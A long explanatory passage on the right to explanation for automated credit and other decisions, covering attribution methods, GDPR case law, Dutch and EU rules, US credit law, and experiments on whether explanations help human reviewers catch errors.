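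A dishonest lender could also manipulate the results. The simplest way is to choose a convenient comparison group, such as the one whose higher average debt changed the applicant's −3 to +9. A more elaborate way is to exploit how SHAP and LIME test a model on invented applicants, some of them implausible, such as a 20-year-old who has been in the same job for 15 years. The lender could write software that detects these applicants and scores them with a harmless formula, but uses a discriminatory one for real people. The attributions would then largely describe the harmless formula.

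Defenders of attribution methods can reply that the methods still help find faults. In 2018 Zech and colleagues found that a neural network for reading chest X-rays was relying on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Rudin, who uses the case to argue for interpretable models, concedes that a post-hoc explanation would also have exposed the problem. A developer looking for faults loses only some time to a misleading explanation, because she can test it before acting on it, but an applicant may spend a year paying off the wrong debt.

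Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling on an exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If the refused applicant asks whether a pay rise of €1,000 would help, the lender can answer her without an attribution by entering €31,000 instead of €30,000 and looking at the score.

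## What explanation an affected person is owed

When the lender reruns its model with an income of €31,000, it answers only one question, and the applicant has to know to ask it. Most people who have just been refused a loan don't know to ask. What the lender should tell her without being asked depends on what she is supposed to be able to do with the answer.

### Four uses of an explanation

Suppose again that the refused applicant has repaid €3,000 of her debt, but the lender's records still show €5,000. With the correct figure, she scores 62 and gets the loan. She can discover the error only if the lender tells her that debt counted and that it used a figure of €5,000. If she hears only that debt counted, she will probably assume that the lender knows what she owes. If the lender sends her everything it holds about her without saying what mattered, the wrong figure may be one line among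 hundreds.

An explanation can help a refused applicant understand the refusal, contest it, correct her data, or adjust her finances so that her next application succeeds. An explanation that is good for one of these purposes can be poor for another.

The trade news site PPC Land (2026) describes a Finnish case in which an automated system refused a man a loan. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He had no data to correct and nothing he could reasonably change, but he had strong grounds to contest the decision. A program that searches only for changes an applicant could make would have excluded sex and mother tongue, so a lender that offers only advice on how to do better next time can hide the best reason for a challenge.

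Even the wording of a counterfactual explanation matters. The lender could tell the applicant, who owes only €2,000, that she needed about €2,333 less debt, or that it would have accepted her with a debt of about €2,667 or less. Both statements come from the same calculation, but the second lets her see at once that something is wrong, because her debt is already below that limit.

Contesting a decision also depends on both sides seeing the same material. The Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) describes online job assessments in which the employer sees more detailed results than the candidate does. The AP considers it difficult, if not impossible, for candidates to defend themselves against results they have not seen.

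### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral right to explanations, whatever the law provides. She bases this right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is roughly a person's ability to represent her interests and values to those making decisions about her, and to further those interests within an institution's rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot simply avoid. For instance, a borrower can switch banks, but the new bank may buy its scores from the same credit agency.

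Opacity threatens this interest because people can't plan around rules they don't know or object to mistakes they can't see. Vredenburgh concludes that people are owed both a causal explanation of how the rules led to the outcome and a normative explanation of what justifies the rules. At the lender, the causal explanation would include the three weights and the applicant's own figures. The normative one would have to justify why a thousand euros of debt lowers the score by three points and not two. Vredenburgh argues that the burden on institutions of providing both is tolerable.

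One serious objection is that other safeguards might protect people better for the same money. A regulator with access to the model and thousands of past decisions could find out that the lender penalises debt too heavily, which no applicant could learn from her own refusal. An individual right also helps only those who use it. PPC Land reports an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents in which nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. A right to an explanation may well be no better known.

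The objection shows that explanations are not enough, but it is a weaker argument against the right to an explanation. An auditor who examines the lender's model cannot know that this applicant has repaid €3,000. The applicant knows, but she will not mention it unless somebody tells her that the lender used a different figure.

The objection is stronger against the normative half of the right. Someone with years of repayment data can judge much better than a refused applicant whether three points is a reasonable weight. A defender of Vredenburgh could reply that people with power over others owe them a justification even when an expert has already checked the rules. That reply rests on respect for the applicant rather than on catching errors, so it will not persuade anyone who values explanations only for their results.

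### A phone contract for €10 a month

The law has mostly addressed the causal half. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Until 2025, it was unclear how much information this required.

The Court of Justice of the EU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had arrived at her score, it said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

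An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law by failing to give CK meaningful information, or at least by failing to explain why it could not. The agency told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again, and that court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose.

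The expert's list contained the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the account was true.

The Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right is to let them express their point of view and contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let them understand which of their data the system used.

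Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step fails this test, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation, but it left that assessment to the court in Vienna. It also ruled that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain.

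The lender's formula has only three terms, so it may not count as complex. But if the lender sent the applicant only "2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years in job", she could not find the mistake, because she would not know that the lender had entered 5 instead of 2. She would also need to know the cut-off of 60 to see that the lender refused her the loan because of the mistake. A few sentences that include her own figures would help her more than the formula.

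The words "actually applied" also restrict post-hoc explanations. Suppose the lender explains its 400-input model's refusals with a simpler model that usually gives the same answer. If the simpler model reached the same refusal in a different way, the lender has described principles it did not apply. Faithfulness is therefore legally required as well as technically desirable, although the court did not discuss particular methods or say how to measure it.

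CK still needs a way to know whether an explanation is true, which the expert's list was meant to provide. She can check her personal data under the general right of access at the start of Article 15, which entitles her to see what an organisation holds about her. If the score she was shown differs from the one behind the refusal, the agency has to explain the difference. The court did not adopt the expert's proposal to give her other people's scores so that she could test the explanation. In practice, she may need a regulator or a judge to check it.

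### Trade secrets and gaming

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold further information to protect a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a company's business secrets.

The Court of Justice of the EU held that a country cannot impose a general exclusion of this kind. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the affected person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

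This removes the company's power to decide alone what is secret. It may not help an ordinary applicant much, because nobody does the weighing until she complains or sues. The court in Luxembourg ruled more than five years after the first Austrian judgment, in a case about a phone contract.

Companies also worry that people will use explanations to game the system by changing the model's inputs without changing what the model is meant to measure. The lender should welcome it if the applicant pays off €2,333 of real debt, because she is then a safer borrower. But she could get the same extra points by moving the debt to her brother's name for a week, which would not make her any safer. The risk is greater for inputs that people can easily change and the lender cannot easily check. It gives the lender little reason to leave someone's years in her job out of an explanation, since her employer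 can confirm them.

PPC Land reports that the AP's draft guidance lets an organisation shorten an explanation because of a genuine intellectual property interest or a concrete and demonstrable risk of manipulation, but not refuse one completely. The organisation must still explain as much as it can, say that it has left something out and why, and tell the person that she can complain to the AP and go to court.

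### The Dutch draft guidance

The AP's draft is the most detailed attempt so far to describe what a good explanation contains. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the regulator published the draft on 21 April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. The draft covers decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The AP distinguishes between a general explanation and a specific one. An organisation must always provide the general explanation, usually before it makes a decision. This explanation describes the process, the categories of personal data the system may use and the overall weight of the factors. The invented lender could state on the application form that it looks at income, debt and time in the current job, and decides by adding up points.

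The specific explanation covers a decision about one person, and the organisation gives it when she asks. It includes the data that affected the decision, the essential elements of the algorithm and the connection between the data and the outcome. The essential elements include the weight of each factor in her case and any intermediate steps, such as a score or a risk category. The refused applicant would see her income of €30,000, her recorded debt of €5,000, her two years in the job, the points for each and the resulting score of 53, and would quickly find the error. The lender normally has one month to reply, but can take two more if the request is complex and it tells her about the delay within the first month.

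The AP also wants organisations to start an explanation with a short overview and let people click through to the details. It cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear. PPC Land reproduces one of the draft's examples of bad practice, in which a lender tells an applicant that she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". The AP would prefer the lender to say that it rejected the application and that the amount requested had the most influence.

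That improved sentence would help the applicant understand the refusal, but it would not let her correct anything, because it includes the factor without the figure. She would also need the rest of the specific explanation, so the short overview is not enough on its own.

### From insightful to opaque

How well an organisation can explain a decision depends on its model, and the AP places models on a scale from insightful to opaque. Small decision trees, small regression models and systems with few rules are at the insightful end. The AP gives the example of a model that predicts house prices in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. It predicts €600,000 for a house of 100 square metres, and anyone can see that another square metre would add €5,000.

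The middle group consists of models that an organisation has to make transparent, such as large decision trees and regression models with many variables. More complex systems, including neural networks, can sometimes be made partly transparent too. The AP is doubtful about SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. It cites an interdisciplinary study that found no available technique complete enough for a person to check the decision, so organisations may have to add information.

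The scale ends with opaque models. These often combine many inputs in ways that are neither linear nor monotonic, and no available technique can recover how they get from input to output. PPC Land reports that the AP sees no technique yet that explains such models sufficiently for automated decisions. An organisation therefore has to establish, before it deploys one, whether it can meet its duty to explain at all.

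The AP seems to ask for more than the Court of Justice did. The court was willing to consider a counterfactual sufficient, and a lender can produce a true one for any model, so even the 400-input model could pass. The AP also wants the applicant to see the weights and intermediate steps, and an opaque model makes that difficult. A Dutch lender that sent only counterfactuals might satisfy a judge but not the regulator.

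A good reason for the stricter view is that a counterfactual about debt would tell the applicant what would have changed the result, but not whether her postcode had also counted against her. She could contest the decision only on the points the lender chose to mention. However, the AP's standard might exclude a model that makes fewer mistakes than any interpretable alternative, and the applicants wrongly refused as a result would not be the same people who benefit from a better explanation.

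The AP also rejects the easiest way to explain a language model's output, which is to ask the model. If someone asks for the square root of 9, the model may output 3 with the explanation that 3 times 3 is 9. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't show how the system produced the answer. Similarly, a model might generate the explanation that a loan applicant was refused because her debt was too high. That could be a sensible reason for refusing her even if it had no influence on the decision.

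Organisations are supposed to consider how they will explain decisions before they build a system. The AP recommends that they choose explanation techniques that suit the model, plan how staff will present the results in plain language, and regularly ask people whether they understood.

The guidance is still a draft, and there is no sign yet of a final version. The AP said it would publish the guidance later in the year, in the programme for CPDP's workshop *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making* on 21 May 2026. Even the final text will only set out how the AP interprets the GDPR, and a court could interpret the regulation differently.

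### The AI Act and US credit law

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

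Article 86 places the duty on the deployer, so a bank that buys a score must explain how it used the score. The bank might comply by saying that the score was the main reason for the refusal and the applicant's income was the other. The GDPR requires more explanation of the score itself. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it supplements the GDPR.

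It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that lawmakers later postponed. But the right applies only if a system is classified as high-risk, and the Commission's proposal for the postponement included the classification rules. People affected by credit scoring or recruitment systems probably cannot rely on Article 86 with confidence before 2 December 2027.

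US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons or that she can ask for them. Saying only that she fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards is not enough. The rule's official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

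The refused applicant might therefore receive a notice that lists her income, her debts and her short time in the job. She would learn that debt counted, but not that the lender had used the wrong amount. If the debt figure came from a credit agency's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to a free copy of the report and lets her dispute errors in it. She has to compare the notice with the report to find the mistake.

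The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules against many lenders, said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders against picking the nearest item from its sample list when the real reason was something else.

Circulars only interpret the law, and the CFPB can withdraw them easily, as it did with dozens of other guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so a lender with an opaque model would still have to state accurate reasons for a refusal even if the CFPB withdrew every circular.

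### What a reviewer can take away

In the US, a lender has the same duty to explain a loan refusal whether a person or a computer made the decision. Some European rights depend on whether the decision was automated, so a lender there can avoid having to explain by adding a human reviewer.

Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic involved "at least in those cases" where a decision is solely automated. Lawyers disagree about whether "at least" sometimes extends the duty to decisions in which a person took part, or merely means that organisations may volunteer more than they owe. The judgment in CK's case does not settle this, because the court ruled only on decisions that fall under Article 22.

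| Right | Applies to | If a reviewer is meaningfully involved |
|---|---|---|
| Access to one's personal data, including scores (GDPR Article 15) | Any processing of personal data | Survives |
| Correction of wrong data (GDPR Article 16) | Any processing of personal data | Survives |
| Information about the logic involved (GDPR Article 15(1)(h)) | Solely automated decisions "at least" | May be lost |
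| Human intervention, a hearing and contestation (GDPR Article 22(3)) | Solely automated decisions based on a contract or consent | Lost |
| Explanation of the AI system's role (AI Act Article 86) | Decisions based on the output of listed high-risk AI systems | Survives, once it applies |
| Specific reasons for refusing credit (US Regulation B) | Refusals of credit | Survives |

An applicant can lose the right to an explanation only if a human reviewer is meaningfully involved in the decision. She keeps it if the reviewer merely clicks to approve the result, or if a bank clerk makes the final decision but the credit agency's score already determines the outcome, as in the SCHUFA case. But if a lender gives its officers the time and authority to consider each file, as regulators want, its decisions are no longer solely automated, and the applicant may no longer be entitled to know how the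 model rated her.

A Dutch investigation shows how requiring human involvement can conflict with requiring an explanation. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) examined 29 debt collection agencies and found that they use algorithms and AI to gather information about debtors, including their social media activity, and to estimate the chance of collecting the money. Some decisions were fully automated. The AP wants a person involved in every decision with serious consequences, and wants agencies to explain clearly to debtors how they use algorithms. But an agency that involves a person in all of these decisions weakens the legal basis for requiring part of that explanation.

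The industry association told the newspaper AD that it supported human review but could not judge whether the sample was typical of its members. The AP plans to discuss the findings with the industry in December. If the agencies respond only by adding staff, they might decide a debtor's case more carefully but explain the decision less well.

The incentive is even stronger for an opaque model. On the AP's reading, a lender may be unable to explain such a model well enough to use it alone. The lender could replace the model with an interpretable one, or keep it and hire officers. Hiring officers may be simpler for a firm that believes its model predicts better. The UK regulator's draft would limit this option, since the regulator expects reviewers to understand the system's logic, but an officer's understanding doesn't help the applicant unless someone passes it on.

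With a conscientious officer in place, the refused applicant can still ask the lender for her data and see that it recorded a debt of €5,000. The lender has to correct the figure. But she may have to guess that the error affected the decision, and the right to correction does not by itself require the lender to reconsider the refusal.

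## Whether explanations help reviewers

A loan officer can use an explanation too. If her screen shows that the software used a debt of €5,000, but a statement in the file shows €2,000, she can correct the figure before the refusal goes out. Rules that expect reviewers to understand a system's logic or interpret its output assume more broadly that reviewers who see why a system reached its output will more often accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. If so, interpretability also improves oversight, and explanations at the lender should raise h, the share of errors that officers correct, without raising f, the share of right decisions that they spoil.

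### Four steps from an explanation to a correction

An explanation leads a reviewer to correct an error only if it is faithful, she reads it, it shows her the error, and she acts on what she has seen.

An explanation leads to a correction only if it identifies the real cause of the error and the reviewer reads it, notices the mistake and overrides the decision. Suppose an outdated debt figure causes a refusal. A post-hoc method might wrongly attribute the refusal to the applicant's short time in her job. If it correctly names the debt, an officer with five minutes per file might not read that far, or might read "debt: −3" and see nothing odd, because the applicant does have a debt. An officer who does notice the mistake might still leave the refusal alone because her manager dislikes overrides. If each of the four steps succeeds in 80% of the cases that reach it, the explanation leads to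 a correction for only about 41% of errors (0.8⁴).

The known faults of attribution methods affect the first step. Experiments with reviewers show what happens at the others.

### A transparent model of apartment prices

An interpretable model removes the problem of faithfulness. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used such a model in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers matched the two versions to give the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

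In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the two-fact model added $350,000 to its estimate for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Participants who saw this short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without its weights. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

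The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because its formula did not account for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment can use. People who could see the weights could work out that the second and third bathrooms had added $700,000, yet they corrected the price less than people who could not see the weights. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

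Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. They also suspected anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Participants in these two experiments had first guessed the model's prediction. Those who knew the formula guessed well, so they already had in mind a price that was much too high when they made their own estimate.

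Two further experiments support this account. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and those who later saw the weights corrected the model's large mistakes as well as the others did. The fourth, with 800 people, dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction and warned half the participants that certain apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who got no warning again made smaller corrections when they saw the weights, and the reported test statistics imply a gap of slightly over a third of a standard deviation. The gap was not significant among those who were warned.

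The participants were not estate agents, and the three-bathroom apartment had no true price because the researchers had invented it. An officer who has used the same scorecard for years may also find its weights less distracting. But the process still failed at the third step, because the explanation was completely faithful and the people who saw it understood it, yet they missed the error more often than those who did not see it.

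### When explanations only increase agreement

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in those studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with or without it. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their results, whether or not they understood its advice.

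At the invented lender, officers who correct 40% of errors and overturn 3% of correct decisions leave 585 errors a month, compared with 500 if nobody reviews anything. Suppose an explanation makes the officers override half as often, whether the software is right or wrong. They now correct 20% of errors and overturn 1.5% of correct decisions, which leaves about 543 errors. The lender would see fewer errors and might conclude that the explanation had improved oversight, although its officers now catch only half as many of the software's mistakes.

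Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The advice came from language-processing models of that period, which were right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Around 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer, according to LIME.

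On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw a highlighted explanation. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on this task or the other two. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong. Accepting more wrong answers because an explanation comes with them is called explanation-induced over-reliance.

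The exception was the book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on this task were easy for people to see, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried explanations written or chosen by a person, in case better explanations would help. For the logic questions, one researcher shortened a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong ones, so a participant could read a sensible argument for a wrong answer. On the reviews, highlights chosen by a person did not significantly improve accuracy over the automatic ones.

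People still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 57% of participants who saw only the AI's answer and confidence rated its help as useful. The figure was 70% when a person had chosen the highlights and the AI presented a counterargument whenever it was unsure. If a lender asked its officers whether the explanations helped, they might say yes even if their decisions had not improved.

### Doctors and wrong recommendations

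*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested whether professionals' knowledge of their subject makes them harder to mislead. In the study, 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictitious patients. The researchers simulated a machine-learning system and made one in three of its recommendations wrong. The wrong recommendations lowered the clinicians' accuracy. The study also compared three types of explanation.

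One explanation was a placebo that mentioned only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes. Another listed four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation. The third gave relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Experts had rated each drug as 0, 0.5 or 1 for each patient, and clinicians averaged 0.357 without any recommendation.

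| Explanation | Average score after a right recommendation | Average score after a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored lowest when a wrong recommendation came with a list of features, and significantly lower than when they had no recommendation. The experiment did not establish that this score was also lower than the 0.298 for a wrong recommendation with no explanation, so it is weak evidence that the features themselves did harm. There was no sign that the features helped clinicians notice the mistake.

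The prescribing rules had the highest score after wrong recommendations, though the differences between types of explanation could be due to chance. Unlike the features, the rules gave clinicians medical information they could compare with the patient.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) examines a more dangerous fault, systematic bias in a model. The Hospitalist reports that 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

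Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% higher with a standard model and its explanations than unaided. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2023), biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3%, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. A hospital that tested only the standard model would have seen the improvement but had no warning that a biased model would reduce accuracy.

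The 2024 study *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Such a test can show that explanations stop people from rejecting good advice, but not whether they help people reject bad advice.

Later evidence from medical imaging is no more encouraging. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. Only eight of the review's studies (15.7%) had a low risk of bias.

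### Explanations that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. In many experiments, checking takes about as much effort as doing the task without help. For instance, following the AI's reasoning about a logic question is nearly as hard as answering the question, so a person has little reason to check it instead of accepting the answer or working it out alone.

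They tested this with mazes, because they could make the mazes harder without changing how an explanation worked. In their first study, 340 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw its suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path always went through a wall, so the study could test whether people would check the explanation and notice the mistake.

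In small mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where solving the puzzle unaided was laborious, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. The result for medium mazes was inconclusive.

Further studies varied the effort and the reward separately. When the AI described the same path in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong exits than when it highlighted the path, and about as many as when it gave no explanation. A bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze, instead of one cent, also reduced over-reliance. The clearest explanation coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit, but that is too small a group to establish that over-reliance can disappear altogether.

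The second step therefore depends partly on working conditions. The lender gets 5% of its decisions wrong, or one file in every 20. An officer who needs five minutes to check a file finds at most one error every 100 minutes. If an explanation cut the check to one minute, she could find one every 20 minutes, and checking would seem much more worthwhile. An officer whose bonus depends on how many files she closes might still skip the check.

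### When a reviewer can verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify whether the answer is correct. They compare useful explanations to solutions to certain mathematical problems, which take very long to find but little time to check. A path through a maze is similar, because a person who is shown the path can trace it without searching for it.

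The format of an explanation matters less than whether it lets the reader verify the answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that states this, the reader can check it quickly. If it rates a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, which may be negative.

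Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, including two from Bansal and colleagues, and in those three, people using the AI without explanations also did better than either alone.

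Fok and Weld found this striking pattern by classifying the explanations themselves after the results were known, which makes a neat division easier to find. The five successes also involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers. The failures included decisions about pretrial detention, lending and sepsis treatment, which are closer to the decisions that oversight laws are meant to cover.

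Verification is difficult in lending because nobody can check a prediction about the future. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical data, one of whom repays while the other defaults. No explanation based on those data could have let an officer tell them apart. The officer can still verify the facts used in the prediction. A list of attributions gives her little to check, but if the screen showed "debt: €5,000" with its date and source, she could compare it with the latest statement in a minute.

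An explanation can also mislead the officer even when it reveals something. The software may give a plausible reason for a wrong decision, such as heavy debt, so she has no cause to suspect it. Or it may reach the right decision for a bad reason. If an applicant would score only 50 even with the correct debt figure, rejecting him was right, and an officer who accepts him after finding the mistake makes the wrong decision. She has to recalculate the score to know whether correcting the mistake changes the decision.

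Fok and Weld also dispute the first of the four steps. They argue that an unfaithful explanation can be useful for a single decision if the reviewer can verify the answer with it. The path on the screen would prove that an exit was correct even if the AI had found the exit some other way. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to find faults in the model or predict how it will behave. It also matters to the refused applicant, who has a right to know what the lender actually did.

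A reviewer who can verify that the system's answer is wrong may still not know the right one. Fok and Weld describe an image task with 1,000 possible labels and an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people recognise every correct answer and reject every wrong one. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82%, since she would accept the AI's correct answers for 10% of the images and label 80% of the rest correctly herself. Someone who is right half the time alone would reach only 55%. A loan officer who rejects a wrong refusal has only one other option, which is to accept the applicant, but a psychiatrist who rejects the wrong antidepressant still has to find the right one.

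### Deciding first and thinking longer

If people skip explanations, a deployer could design the software to make skipping harder. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs, which it calls cognitive forcing functions. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

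The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestions and explanations immediately, some used the forcing designs, and others had no AI. Each choice had about ten options. The results for identifying the ingredient were:

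| Participants | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| With an explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| With a forcing design | 27% | 48% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of wrong suggestions that people corrected. But people without AI were right on almost half of the same pictures, so the designs removed only part of the harm. They also barely changed overall accuracy, which suggests that people made slightly more mistakes when the AI was right. Everyone would have done better on this choice by accepting every suggestion, because the AI was right 75% of the time.

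The experiment supports making people think before they see an answer, but it does not show that deciding first works better than waiting, because the three designs did not differ significantly. The third apartment experiment fits the same idea, since the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared when people had made their own estimates first. That comparison is indirect, though, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to decide first or later within one experiment.

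Forcing designs use up reviewers' time and goodwill. A 30-second delay on each of 100 files would take 50 minutes of an officer's day. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants considered the forcing designs more complex, and that people who generally enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from them on the complete task of choosing an ingredient and its replacement. A lender might therefore reserve decide-first review for applications where its software's predictions are least certain, so that officers have time to form their own view.

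### Where the model is unreliable

An explanation of one output shows why the software refused a particular applicant, while a reviewer can use information about the software's reliability to decide which refusals to question. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail in snow. An experienced photographer knows this and overrides it in a snowy landscape, without needing an explanation of each exposure.

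They argue that a reviewer should rely on a system when she can expect it to do better than she would. By this standard, a reviewer who follows a system that is almost always right has acted sensibly even in a case where it is wrong. To apply the standard well, she needs to know how the system's accuracy varies between types of case, which she cannot learn from a list of attributions for one applicant.

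The AI's own confidence is a simple guide to which answers to check. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI made eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews, seven of them among the 25 reviews about which it was less confident. By the break-even formula, to improve on the AI, people checking all 50 answers had to be more than 5.25 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. For the less confident half, a ratio of about 2.6 was enough.

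In one version of the experiment, the AI gave only the reason for its answer when it was confident and added the best counterargument when it was not. Participants followed the less confident answers less often, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Most of the less confident answers were right, so people still had to work out which ones to reject. In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence alongside its explanation also made no significant difference.

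A warning can be more specific than a confidence score. The message about unusual apartments showed people what to look at and led to larger corrections, whether or not they could see the model's weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a second model could identify such cases automatically. This would work only for problems the second model can detect, so it could not flag an outdated debt figure that looks normal.

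An interpretable model can help the people who write these warnings. The researchers found their misleading apartments easily because they could see the model's high weight on bathrooms. Similarly, an analyst reading the lender's scorecard would notice that it gives four points for every year in a job, without limit. An applicant with no debt and 15 years in a job therefore gets 60 points and a loan, regardless of income. The lender could then tell its officers to examine applicants with many years in a job and very low incomes. The officers would benefit from the interpretable model without having to study its weights for every file.

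### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn a score into a fluent paragraph, which is easier to read than a list of attributions but may also make a wrong decision more convincing. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier research in which explanations could increase people's reliance on language models, while expressions of uncertainty could reduce it. People also tended to trust older decision-support systems more when those systems provided explanations.

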